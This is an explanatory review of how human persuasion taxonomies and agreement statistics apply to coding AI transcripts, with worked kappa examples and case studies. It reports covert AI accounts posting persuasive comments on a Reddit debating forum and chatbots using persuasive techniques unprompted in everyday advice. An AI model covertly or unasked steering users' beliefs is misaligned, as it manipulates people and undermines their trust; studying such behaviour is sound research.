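# Human persuasion categories applied to AI transcripts: reliability and validity

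## Persuasion categories, transcript coding and how both are tested

A persuasion taxonomy is a list of named persuasion techniques with definitions, used to classify messages. The best-known taxonomies describe human persuaders such as salespeople, fundraisers, parents and orators. Since chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) began to advise, sell and argue, researchers have applied the same lists to machine-written text, increasingly prompting a second LLM to do the labelling. The resulting counts are useful only if other coders would have given the same labels and the labels measure what their names suggest.

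Coding is the assignment of categories to pieces of a transcript by written rules. Take a user who tells a chatbot that they would rather put off going to the dentist, and this invented reply:

> You've clearly thought about this, and wanting to put it off is understandable. Still, dentists advise regular check-ups even when nothing hurts, and most people who go say it took less time than they feared. You told me in January that you wanted to stop ignoring your teeth. The practice near you has two openings left this week. Shall I draft the booking message?

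A coder using psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence would find authority in the dentists' advice, social proof in "most people who go" and commitment in the reminder about January. The opening compliment could count as liking, though another coder might see it as ordinary politeness. Mentioning the two remaining appointments counts as scarcity if the coder reads it as pressure rather than as a plain fact about availability. The offer to draft a message doesn't count as reciprocity, which depends on favours already done. The reply therefore carries three to five labels, depending on the coder.

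### Three sources of categories

Cialdini's principles are claims about listeners, each naming a mental shortcut that makes people more willing to say yes. The definitions below follow *The Science of Persuasion*, from Cialdini's organisation Influence at Work, and *Influence*, a London Business School article by Cialdini and the consultant Steve Martin.

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to give back when they have received a gift, a service or a kindness.
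- Commitment, or consistency: people like to act in line with what they have already said or done, above all if they did it voluntarily, with some effort and in public.
- Social proof: people choose what to do by looking at what others like them do.
- Authority: people follow credible, knowledgeable experts.
- Liking: people prefer to say yes to those they like, and they tend to like people who resemble them, compliment them or work with them towards a shared goal.
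- Scarcity: people want a thing more when less of it is available.
- Unity, which Cialdini added later as a seventh principle: people say yes more readily to someone who shares an identity with them, such as a fellow supporter of the same football team.

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, traces Cialdini's original six principles to older psychology, including research on conformity, obedience and the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. That research, like Cialdini's own examples, mostly concerns what people do. In one restaurant study that Influence at Work describes, a single mint with the bill raised tips by about 3% and two mints raised them by 14%. A coder reading a transcript sees neither an act like giving a mint nor its effect, only words that look as if they might set off the shortcut. The coder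 also has to assume that a principle which presupposes a certain kind of speaker still applies when the speaker is a chatbot.

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published a longer list in 1967, of 16 tactics for what they called compliance-gaining, which means getting someone to do something whether or not their beliefs change. Ten of the tactics come in pairs. The persuader can promise a reward or threaten a punishment. In positive and negative expertise, the reward or punishment follows naturally from what the target does, as when a parent points out that good grades lead to good jobs. In positive and negative self-feeling, the persuader predicts that the target will feel better or worse about themselves. In positive and negative esteem, the persuader predicts what people the target values will think of them. In positive and negative altercasting, the persuader says that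 someone with good qualities would comply, or that only someone with bad qualities would refuse. The remaining six are liking (being friendly first, to put the target in a good mood), pre-giving (rewarding before asking), aversive stimulation (punishing until the target complies), debt (calling in past favours), moral appeal (saying that refusal would be immoral) and altruism (saying that the persuader badly needs the help).

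Marwell and Schmitt studied their sixteen tactics with a questionnaire and used no transcripts to derive or test them. Boster (1977) recounts in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* that they gave 608 undergraduates four imagined situations, each with one ready-made message per tactic, and asked which messages the students would use. Later researchers were able to write a suitable message for every tactic in eleven further situations, which is good evidence that the list can be used to generate messages. Recognising a tactic in a message someone else wrote is a different task, and Boster gives an example of how it goes wrong. A father who tells his son that his friends would be proud of good maths results is using positive esteem, but he is also describing a good consequence of compliance, which is positive expertise. Boster also reanalysed the questionnaire data and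 found that the students' choices fitted a model with a single dimension, which was how pleasant or unpleasant they expected the message to be for the listener. Sixteen labels may therefore be more than are needed to describe how persuaders differ, even if all sixteen are useful for describing messages.

Aristotle's division is much coarser. Reed College's *Aristotle & Persuasion*, a teaching handout on the *Rhetoric*, lists argument (logos), the speaker's character (ethos) and the disposition the speaker creates in the hearer (pathos). In the dentist reply, the remark that check-ups matter even when nothing hurts is logos, though the argument is thin, and the compliment is arguably pathos. Coders will probably agree more often on three categories than on sixteen, but learn less from each label.

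Modern researchers mix these sources freely. Bozdag and colleagues list taxonomies with eight, ten, 22 and 40 techniques and conclude that the field still has no unified scheme. Some of these taxonomies are tied to one task, such as one with a category for information about a particular donation. Two studies that both report "authority" may therefore have counted different things.

### From transcript to labels

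The first decision in a coding project is the unit, the piece of text that receives a label, which might be a sentence, a turn (one uninterrupted contribution by one party) or a whole conversation. Prevalence, the share of units in which a category occurs, can vary widely with this choice, so readers need to know the unit to interpret it. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, coded conversations in which one person asks another for a charitable donation. Appeals to norms and morality made up 12.6% of the persuaders' turns but occurred in 72% of the conversations.

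The researchers also have to decide whether a unit can have several labels and how much context the coder sees. If the dentist reply can have only one label, the coder has to leave out four of the five that could apply. If the coder sees only that turn, they can't check whether the user said anything in January, so they can't tell a reminder from a fabrication.

Coders follow a codebook of written definitions, examples and decision rules. Definitions alone rarely settle the hard cases, so a good codebook also lists what to leave out. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) give clear examples in *How Far Did They Go?*. They coded 1,532 comments that covert AI accounts had posted on a Reddit debating forum, looking among other things for cues to well-known errors of reasoning. For the "law of small numbers" (generalising from a few cases), they counted an anecdote only if a general claim followed it. They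 did not count emotional language that merely accompanied a sound argument as an appeal to feeling over analysis. Nor did they count a comment as showing a bias if it only pointed out that bias in someone else's reasoning. Under a similar rule for the dentist reply, coders might apply scarcity only where the message offers limited availability as a reason to act, not where it merely states availability. The reply would probably lose its scarcity label under that rule, though it would keep the label under a different one.

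Coders then practise on trial material, compare their labels and revise the codebook. Petrova and colleagues merged 45 candidate strategies into 41 after a pilot showed that some, such as moral appeals and appeals to values, were hard to tell apart. Jaidka and Ahmed wrote their exclusion rules after two annotators reviewed a first round of machine labels and found recurring mistakes. The final test should use fresh material, because a codebook revised to fix the errors in one sample will do well on that sample. Jaidka and Ahmed tested the revised version on the same 400 items and rightly describe their accuracy figures as an upper bound.

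In the test, at least two people label the same units in blind coding, each without seeing anyone else's labels or a machine's. The researchers then compute inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent coders give the same labels to the same material. The coders discuss their disagreements only after this calculation, then settle on a reference label for each unit.

Once the reference labels exist, an LLM coder (a large language model prompted with the codebook) labels the remaining thousands of turns, usually with its randomness setting near zero so that repeated runs give similar answers. Comparing its labels with the reference labels shows how often it errs and in which direction, so researchers can statistically correct the final counts. Careful projects run several models from different developers, since the choice of model can also change the result.

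### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units that two coders label the same way. Coders who hardly read the text can still score well on it, because if a category is rare and both coders nearly always answer "absent", they will nearly always agree.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation-free version of the formula that *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, sets out:

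kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would match if each applied the label at random, at their own overall rate. Kappa is the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value means the coders agreed less often than expected by chance.

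Suppose two coders label 100 turns and agree on 94 of them. Here are two ways that can happen.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply the label | 4 | 47 |
| Only the first coder applies it | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second coder applies it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither applies it | 90 | 47 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 |

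When the category is rare, each coder finds it in 7 turns. By chance, both would say "present" in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 of turns and "absent" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649, so chance agreement is 0.8698. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.54. When the category is common, each coder finds it in 50 turns, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

Statisticians disagree about how to interpret this gap. Many call it the prevalence paradox and treat the low value as a defect of kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports a similar real case. Two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 matches were "yes". Rearranging the matches into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77 without changing the raw agreement. *Move Fast and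 Mend Things* (2026), which analyses social media commentary about AI harms, reports a kappa of zero in subsets where one annotator chose the same answer every time. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks when one answer dominates. AC1 would be about 0.93 for the rare category in the table.

For persuasion research, the low kappa is usually more useful than the high AC1, because the rare categories (threats, guilt, flattery) tend to be the ones people worry about. In the rare-category example, the coders flagged ten turns between them but agreed on only four. That disagreement matters to anyone who picks out a turn that one coder marked as a threat, but the AC1 of 0.93 mostly reflects the 90 turns that neither coder flagged. The examiners' 0.18 reflects a similar disagreement, as they agreed on only one of the eight eyes that at least one of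 them rated "no".

Kappa becomes unstable when the counts are tiny. In *A Phenomenal Person and Doctor*, a study of thank-you letters to medical staff, one coder found a certain category once and the other found it twice, which is too little data for any statistic to be very informative. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa solves most of the problem, because readers can then see whether a low value comes from real disagreement or from having very few sentences in the category.

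Researchers can also build a test sample in which a rare category is common. This makes kappa more stable, but the result no longer describes the full corpus. For base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something is, Jaidka and Ahmed report 88% agreement between their annotators and a kappa of 0.758. Both figures can be correct only if about half the test items carried the label, but the category appears in 1.4% of the full set of comments.

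Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha estimates expected disagreement from the labels pooled across all coders. In the rare-category example, the coders disagree on 6 turns in 100, so observed disagreement is 0.06. Their 200 labels include 14 "present" and 186 "absent", and two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 14 × 186 / (200 × 199), or about 0.131. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.131, again about 0.54. Alpha and kappa will usually be this close when there are two coders and no missing data. Alpha is useful when there are more coders, when some coders skipped some units, or when the labels form a scale. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025) notes in its overview of such coefficients that alpha works for any number of raters and any type of measurement.

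Kappa for a taxonomy with many categories can be summarized as a macro average or a micro figure. The macro average is the mean of the kappas for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The micro figure is a single kappa computed after pooling every decision into one table. If the two examples above were categories in the same codebook, the macro average would be 0.71 and the micro figure 0.85.

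Pooling decisions across categories can greatly inflate kappa. Suppose two coders assign labels at random, but both know that one category appears in 90% of turns and another in 10%. Within each category they agree 82% of the time, and kappa is zero. When the categories are pooled, each coder says "present" in half of all decisions, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.64, only because the coders know which category is common. Separate figures can also be misleading. *RedactionBench* (2026), a test of how well systems remove sensitive details from text, treats alpha computed separately for each type of passage as unreliable because it falls sharply when nearly every passage of a type gets the same label. Both objections are fair, and the practical answer is to report the figures for each category and explain how the overall figure was calculated. Jaidka and Ahmed's overall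 kappa of 0.835 is a macro average of eight values that range from 0.757 to 1.000.

### Checking a machine's labels

Blind coding is slow, so many projects use a quicker method in which people check an LLM coder's labels and mark each one right or wrong. This is a different test, because the person starts from a plausible answer and has to find a reason to reject it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much seeing a model's suggested labels changes the labels people choose. They recruited 410 annotators to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, for instance about vaccination decisions, with five people reading each excerpt. Some saw only the text, while others also saw a model's suggestions, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the interface. The main comparison used 200 excerpts and suggestions from GPT-4. The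 majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked unaided, and by 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a coder's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels used to score it had changed, while its own labels had not.

The findings themselves also differed. Unaided annotators found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while annotators who had seen suggestions found it in 19. The annotators who had suggestions were no faster.

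Agreement between annotators rises for the same reason. Full consensus among the five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the suggestions were pre-highlighted. Two people who defer to the same machine will agree with each other, so their agreement is evidence of the machine's influence more than of the category's clarity.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) offers some evidence the other way. Two annotators corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, then worked without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly and the job took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to correcting. Two people and 40 fragments are weak evidence against an experiment with 410 annotators. The result does suggest that the size of the effect depends on the task, and emotions may be easier to label than themes from someone else's codebook. Schroeder and colleagues also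 note that their crowdworkers may be more suggestible than specialists.

Persuasion studies differ in how they handle this. Jaidka and Ahmed report kappas of 0.895 and 0.920 between their model and the two annotators. But they built each annotator's labels by taking the machine's labels and flipping those the annotator had marked wrong, so every item on which a person went along with the machine counts as independent agreement. Petrova and colleagues had an expert review 100 machine labels, and the expert confirmed 84. They report this as accuracy and decline to compute kappa because nobody had coded blind. Their figure looks less impressive than the kappas but is easier to interpret. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they write, uses a simple fix in which annotators record their own judgement before the interface shows them the model's.

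A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for people to wave through. It would not make the check any more independent.

### What 90.1% agreement can hide

A study of health videos shows how these problems combine. For *Dharma, Data and Deception*, Munir, Kandala and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of 100 YouTube videos that promote or debunk cow urine as a remedy. They wrote a taxonomy of 14 tactics, drawing on Aristotle, Cialdini and theories of health communication, and had six language models tag the tactics in the transcripts. Four people then marked whether they agreed with the models' tags. Raw agreement among the annotators was 90.1%. The abstract presents this as confirming the taxonomy's reliability, but the paper gives no kappa or alpha.

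The annotators accepted about 92% of the tags on average. Two people who each accept 92% of tags at random will agree about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92 plus 0.08 × 0.08). Against that baseline, the observed agreement of 90.1% gives a kappa of roughly 0.33. This rough estimate assumes that everyone accepted tags at the same rate, and the paper's counts don't match (it reports 2,471 decisions, but the tallies by tactic add up to 2,944). Still, nothing in the published numbers supports a kappa near 0.9.

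Agreement also varied widely between categories. It was 96.7% for efficacy appeals, which claim that a remedy works, and 66.7% for moral obligation. On the same rough calculation, agreement on moral obligation is no better than chance, though 24 tags are too few for a reliable estimate. Denialism and rebuttal had 120 tags and 68.6% agreement, where chance alone would give about 67%. The annotators accepted all 37 tags for conspiracy framing, so agreement was perfect and kappa can't be computed. Conspiracy framing may be easy to spot, or the annotators may have been reluctant to reject tags, and we can't tell which from labels with no rejections.

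People who only judge existing tags can estimate precision, the share of tags that are right, but not recall, the share of real instances that the coder found. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as an upper bound on precision. Recall matters here because the models differed greatly in how much they tagged. GPT-5 placed about 20 tags per transcript and GPT-4o about 3, and the annotators accepted roughly 91% and 90% of them, respectively. If those judgements are sound, GPT-4o missed most of the tactics present. It found no fear appeals in the entire collection, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found more than two per thousand words. A researcher who used only GPT-4o would have reported that the debate contained no fear appeals, and the 90% acceptance rate would have made that result look reliable.

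The study's broader contrast looks more robust. Promoters relied more on efficacy, tradition and calls to action than debunkers did, and the difference was statistically significant in the labels of four of the six models. A comparison within one coder's labels can hold even when errors make the absolute counts useless, provided the coder errs about equally on both groups.

### Validity

Blind coding with a kappa of 0.9 would have shown that coders apply the rules consistently, but not whether the rules identify persuasion.

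Construct validity is whether a label measures the concept it names. Two coders who tag every mention of a doctor as an appeal to authority will agree perfectly, but they will have measured only mentions of doctors. Language models make this problem worse because they can share an interpretation that people don't. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, GPT-4's labels matched those of Llama, a model from a different developer, with an average F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against unaided human readers. The models may agree because they misinterpret the categories in the same way, or because they applied the codebook more carefully than the human readers did. Agreement statistics cannot distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to debate individual cases against the definitions.

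A label has discriminant validity if coders don't apply it where the concept is absent. The statement that dentists advise regular check-ups is a nudge when the user wants to stay home, but it is just an answer if the user asked how often dentists recommend a check-up. To test discriminant validity, a researcher needs to have coders label material with no persuasion in it, such as recipes or replies to factual questions, and count how often they apply the label anyway. Agreement between coders is not enough, because coders who share a habit of seeing appeals to authority everywhere will also agree when they mislabel the recipes.

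Predictive validity is whether a label predicts an outcome it should be related to, such as a change of belief or a donation. Testing it requires a corpus that records the outcome, and most transcripts end too early to include it. A failed prediction is hard to interpret because the label can accurately describe what a speaker tried even if the attempt didn't work or listeners responded differently. A successful prediction is also ambiguous, since persuaders may save certain tactics for people who already seem willing.

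Measurement invariance means that a label has the same meaning and the same error rate in two kinds of material, here human and AI text. Suppose people and chatbots both flatter in 20% of their turns, but an LLM coder catches 90% of the human flattery and only 60% of the chatbot flattery, which is smoother and more evenly spread. The study will report 18% for people and 12% for chatbots and wrongly conclude that chatbots flatter less. Kappa may still be high in both sets if two coders miss the same flattery.

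Jaidka and Ahmed's most striking claim depends on this kind of comparison. External sources appear as authority in 74.8% of the covert AI comments, whereas earlier studies found no authority claim in most human comments on the same forum. The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the human figures come from other projects and other threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed leave a direct comparison within the same threads to future work. Until one coder with known error rates codes both kinds of comment, the measured gap between human and machine persuaders will partly reflect differences between coders.

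## Cialdini's principles in hostage negotiation transcripts

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, applied Cialdini's principles to transcripts more than a decade before chatbots could argue. *Persuasion detection in conversation* (Gilbert, 2010) used the principles to label 37 hostage negotiations, some from public sources and others from private sources with personal details removed. Hostage negotiations probably suit the principles as well as any human speech, because a police negotiator wants something specific and may talk for hours to a person who doesn't want to give it. If coders can't agree on which sentences in these transcripts appeal to authority, we shouldn't expect them to agree when a chatbot gives everyday advice, such as to see a dentist.

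The transcripts came from the police and the FBI. One set records the 1993 standoff between federal agents and the Branch Davidians, a religious group, near Waco, Texas. The team chose negotiations because Twitter, text messages and chat rooms contained few direct attempts to persuade, according to AcaWiki's online summary of *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*, the 2011 paper that described the finished corpus. Even in the negotiations, fewer than 12% of the 18,847 utterances counted as persuasive, which leaves at most about 2,260 for all the principles combined.

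### Two rounds of coding

According to AcaWiki's *Persuasion detection in conversation*, a summary of the thesis, three annotators tagged the transcripts in two rounds. In the first round, they treated each turn as one utterance and looked for Cialdini's six principles plus a category called "reason". If a turn contained several kinds of persuasion, they ranked the kinds by importance. The average kappa was about 0.41 for transcripts of more than 200 utterances.

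The annotators then rewrote the rules. They dropped "reason" because it was hard to apply, added "other" for persuasion that fitted none of the principles, and improved the definitions and examples. They also tagged the hostage takers' own attempts at persuasion more consistently. Gilbert reports an average kappa of 0.78 after these changes, again for the longer transcripts. The annotators settled the remaining disagreements to produce the final labels.

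Converting the two kappas into illustrative counts shows a large improvement. Suppose each coder finds persuasion in 12 of every 100 utterances, spread evenly over eight persuasive labels (the finished corpus splits commitment from consistency and includes "other"). Chance agreement is then about 0.78, nearly all of it on utterances that contain no persuasion. With a kappa of 0.41, two coders agree on about 87 utterances in 100, while a coder who always wrote "no persuasion" would agree with either of them on 88. Of the 12 utterances that one coder marks as persuasive, the other gives the same label to at most five. With a kappa of 0.78, they agree on about 95 utterances in 100, and on the label for between seven and ten of the 12.

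Some of it surely came from clearer definitions and some from making the task easier, but removing "reason" looks like a significant loss. *Believe Me—We Can Do This!* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2011), a related study of blog posts, merged Cialdini's principles with Marwell and Schmitt's tactics and kept a "reason" label for causal arguments, examples and the like. It was the most common tactic, with 408 passages against 154 for the runner-up, and coders agreed on it fairly well (alpha 0.76). It also helped a classifier recognise persuasive posts more than any other tactic did. A scheme with no label for giving reasons may therefore miss the most ordinary way of persuading someone.

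In the hostage corpus such utterances had to go into "other", if the annotators counted them at all. Promises probably went there too, since Cialdini, unlike Marwell and Schmitt, has no category for them. AcaWiki's list of the word pairs that best predicted persuasion includes "I guarantee" and "your safety". When two coders both choose "other", they agree only that none of the taxonomy's named categories fits the utterance.

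The annotators also seem to have tested the revised rules on the same transcripts that had exposed the faults in the old rules, so new coders with new transcripts would probably score somewhat below 0.78.

Ortiz (2010), in *Machine learning techniques for persuasion detection in conversation*, trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus. All three beat the baseline, but none was good enough for practical use, and the Waco transcripts differed significantly from the rest. The classifiers partly learned what people talk about in a siege, which may help explain these results. "That gun" and "gun down" were among the best predictors of persuasion, while "jesus", "christ" and "seals" were among the words that least suggested it, presumably because the Davidians' leader spent much of the siege explaining the seven seals of the Book of Revelation.

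The blog study also had poor agreement at first and improved it by revising the instructions. In a pilot on 30 posts, with little guidance, the researchers themselves reached a kappa of only 0.4. They often couldn't tell whether a writer was trying to change anyone's mind or just stating an opinion. They then told coders to look for justifications and to count only blatant attempts to persuade. Agreement on whether a post was persuasive reached an alpha of 0.84. Agreement on the tactics ranged from 0.40 for scarcity, which had just 11 passages, to 0.89 for linking a belief with the traits of good or bad people. It tended to be highest for tactics that coders could recognize from particular words.

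Persuasion was even rarer in the blogs than in the negotiations, appearing in 457 of 25,048 posts. When Anand and colleagues looked at posts labeled persuasive that their classifier had missed, they found that 16% were strongly worded opinions with too little justification to satisfy the codebook. Three annotators had marked many of these as persuasive. The researchers suspect that the annotators had lowered their standards together after reading so many posts with no persuasion in them.

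### Finding the passage as well as naming it

Gilbert's annotators had the advantage of text already divided into utterances, whereas propaganda researchers often ask coders to find the persuasive passage as well as label it. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, had professional annotators mark 18 techniques in 451 articles, which took 395 hours. They chose professionals partly because ordinary annotators in early trials rarely recognised propaganda they agreed with.

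Kappa doesn't suit this task because the coders have no shared list of units to compare. *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure* (Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier, 2015) introduces gamma, which is designed for such tasks. Gamma pairs the passages that one coder marked with those that another marked. A pair adds a penalty if its passages start or end in different places, and a further penalty if their labels differ. An unpaired passage also adds a penalty. Gamma uses the set of pairs with the lowest total penalty for the whole text, then corrects for chance with the same formula as alpha.

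Da San Martino and colleagues give "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" as an example of loaded language. If one coder gives the whole phrase that label and another gives it only to "childish shouting", the penalty is small. If the second coder labels "childish shouting" as name calling instead, the penalty is larger. If the second coder marks nothing, the first coder's passage is unmatched.

The annotators worked in two pairs. Their agreement on where the passages were, regardless of technique, was low, with a gamma of 0.30 in one pair and 0.34 in the other. Gamma fell to 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique labels also had to match. The researchers consider these values low even though they call gamma a pessimistic measure. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites the values as evidence that the task is inherently difficult and subjective.

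Adding the labels lowers gamma only slightly, so the annotators mostly agreed on a passage's label once both had found it. Their main problem was missing passages. In 11,122 cases, only one annotator had marked the passage, and after discussion the teams kept 5,921 of these, or 53%. The final corpus has 7,485 passages, so if the two counts are comparable, about four in five are ones that a trained professional had missed.

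### Agreement with the final label

Each pair of annotators then met with a third person, a consolidator, to settle the final labels. The annotators agree much more closely with those final labels, with gamma ranging from 0.39 to 0.74 when labels are included.

Comparing coders' original labels with the final labels overstates the coders' reliability, because the final labels are partly their own. As an extreme example, suppose 100 sentences contain 20 instances of a technique, and one coder finds ten of them while the other finds the other ten. The kappa between them is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. They then meet and accept each other's finds, so the final labels include all 20. Each coder's original labels now match the final labels on 90 sentences. Chance agreement is 0.74, so kappa is 0.62, even though neither coder's original labels have changed.

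*SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021), which describes a competition on detecting persuasion techniques in memes, reports only how well each annotator agreed with the team's final decision. Three annotators labelled each of 950 memes using a list of 22 techniques, and the whole team of six then discussed every meme to reach that decision. The annotators' alphas against it were 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, an average of 0.77. The process had another built-in source of agreement, because the team first settled the labels for a meme's text and then showed them to the annotators who were about to label the text and image together. This was a sensible way to focus their attention on the image, but it gave them part of the answer they would later be scored against.

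The average of 0.77 is almost the same as the 0.78 from the hostage transcripts. Gilbert's figure is better evidence of reliability because it compares annotators with one another.

Agreement between annotators can also depend on who trained them. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), six teams with a total of 51 annotators labelled news posts for propaganda. On average, kappa was more than 0.21 higher within teams than across them. Each team wrote its own guidelines and seems to have developed its own idea of propaganda. A high kappa within one laboratory may therefore be weak evidence that another laboratory would label the same text the same way.

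### Taxonomic disorder

Communication researchers had criticized the lists themselves well before anyone computed these figures. In *Classifying Compliance Gaining Messages: Taxonomic Disorder and Strategic Confusion* (1994), Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole gathered more than 820 persuasive strategies from the academic literature and reduced them to 64. They objected that the categories overlap, that the definitions mix a message's form with its content and purpose, and that no theory explains why a list has the categories it does.

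The 18 propaganda techniques have the same problem with definitions. Slogans are defined by form (a short, striking phrase), flag-waving by content (an appeal to national or group feeling), and intentional vagueness by the writer's intent. A single phrase can therefore be all three. Da San Martino and colleagues give "Make America great again!" as their example of a slogan, and it fits flag-waving equally well. Coders who can apply several labels can use both, but those who must choose one have to decide whether form matters more than content, and the definitions include no rule for this.

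In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators had to give each tweet one broad category and then choose only its most significant technique. They agreed moderately well on the broad categories and much less on the techniques. The researchers found that many tweets had several parts that could each have taken a different label.

Purpose causes the most trouble because coders have to infer it. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (2026) compares two ways of labelling propaganda tweets and reports a kappa of 0.309 for categories based on the writer's intent and 0.594 for a simpler scheme. According to the paper, annotators often disagreed because a tweet could plausibly have had several intents at once, not because the guidelines were unclear. More training might raise the kappa for the intent-based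 categories, but perhaps only by teaching annotators to make the same guess.

Da San Martino and colleagues found inventories of seven, 24 and 69 propaganda techniques. The lengths differ mostly because some authors leave techniques out or define one so broadly that it covers several of another author's. The lists aren't based on a theory of what makes two techniques different, so it's hard to say which count is correct.

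Defenders of the lists reply that a list can be useful for description without being a theory. Marwell and Schmitt (1967), founders of the genre, offered only a "preliminary list" of strategies in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, as part of an attempt to build a model. Others tried to improve the lists by starting from messages that people had composed. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argues that a taxonomy made this way is more valid and more reliable. Some research questions are also descriptive. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators* compares how lawyers use a handful of Kellermann's own strategies in negotiation and in court, which requires clear categories but no explanation of why the strategies work.

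An undergraduate thesis, *A Computational Study of Persuasion in Dialogue* (2026), gives the defenders some support. It used language models to label several sets of conversations with categories inspired by Cialdini. The labels and other features of the language were weak predictors of whether the speakers ended up agreeing, but they did vary with whether the speakers had been asked to persuade, to compromise or simply to talk. Labels like these could help describe how conversations differ, even if they explain little about how people change their minds.

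The reply seems right about theory but doesn't help much with overlap between categories. A descriptive list of tactics doesn't need a theory behind it, but two people coding the same message should choose the same category. The description also has to match what people do. *Compliance gaining message selection* (1988) tested three ways of analysing questionnaires in which people choose among listed tactics: one tactic at a time, in groups, or as a single total. Only one corresponded to the messages people actually produced.

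Overlapping labels, missed instances and a large "other" category in a study of AI transcripts aren't necessarily peculiar to machines. Studies of human speech and writing had the same problems, and some of their coders agreed mainly because they had trained together. A kappa near 0.4 on chatbot text would match the agreement Gilbert's annotators reached with their first set of rules. To attribute these problems to the chatbot, a researcher would need to show that the same coders, using the same codebook, do better on human speech or writing.

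## Everyday chatbot advice coded with forty human techniques

In the hostage negotiations, fewer than 12% of utterances counted as persuasive. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) report a share of nearly 100% for ordinary advice conversations with chatbots. They define spontaneous persuasion as the use of persuasive techniques in everyday conversations that don't call for persuasion. In their opening example, a depressed student asks a chatbot for help with unfinished assignments. The chatbot mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, which the researchers label social proof. It adds that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, which they label evidence-based persuasion. A friend might offer the first fact as comfort and the second as background, so the coders' interpretation of these labels matters a great deal.

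### 6,000 simulated conversations

The conversations started from 40 Reddit posts, ten of the most upvoted from each of four forums: explainlikeimfive (where people ask for simple explanations), mentalhealth, AskMarketing and politics. The researchers turned each post into a one-sentence question, such as why so many people now react badly to gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Five models wrote the answers: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. An LLM played the user in one of 15 response styles, which included venting, arguing, asking for facts and telling anecdotes. It ended the conversation once it judged that the user had the information they wanted.

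The researchers instructed the model only to write the AI's next response in one condition, and to write a persuasive response in the other. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two conditions produced 6,000 conversations. For comparison, the researchers collected 372 top comments that people had written under the same Reddit posts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then served as the LLM coder, applying a list of 40 techniques in 15 families that Zeng and colleagues had compiled in 2024 for another purpose. The list is much broader than Cialdini's. Besides social proof and reciprocity, it includes logical appeal, framing, encouragement, compliments and threats.

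*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) gives short definitions of six of the techniques. It defines logical appeals as arguments "grounded in coherent reasoning, with clear cause-effect relationships" and evidence-based persuasion as appeals supported by data, statistics or verifiable facts. Neither definition includes the speaker's aim, whereas a negative emotional appeal uses fear, guilt or anger "to prompt action". The omission did no harm in the paper's own experiment, because every message opened by telling a model which answer to accept and the technique only supplied the support. But a coder reading someone else's message can't assume that it argues for anything.

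### Results of the audit

The coder found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI turns and in 63.4% of the human comments. The table shows four of the techniques. Several of its figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.

| Technique | AI turns, no instruction to persuade | Human comments | AI turns, instruction to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
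| Logical Appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Reflective Thinking | 21.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% | not reported |

Judging by the examples in the coder's instructions, Framing means presenting a situation in a more favourable light, and Reflective Thinking means asking questions that lead users to their own reasons.

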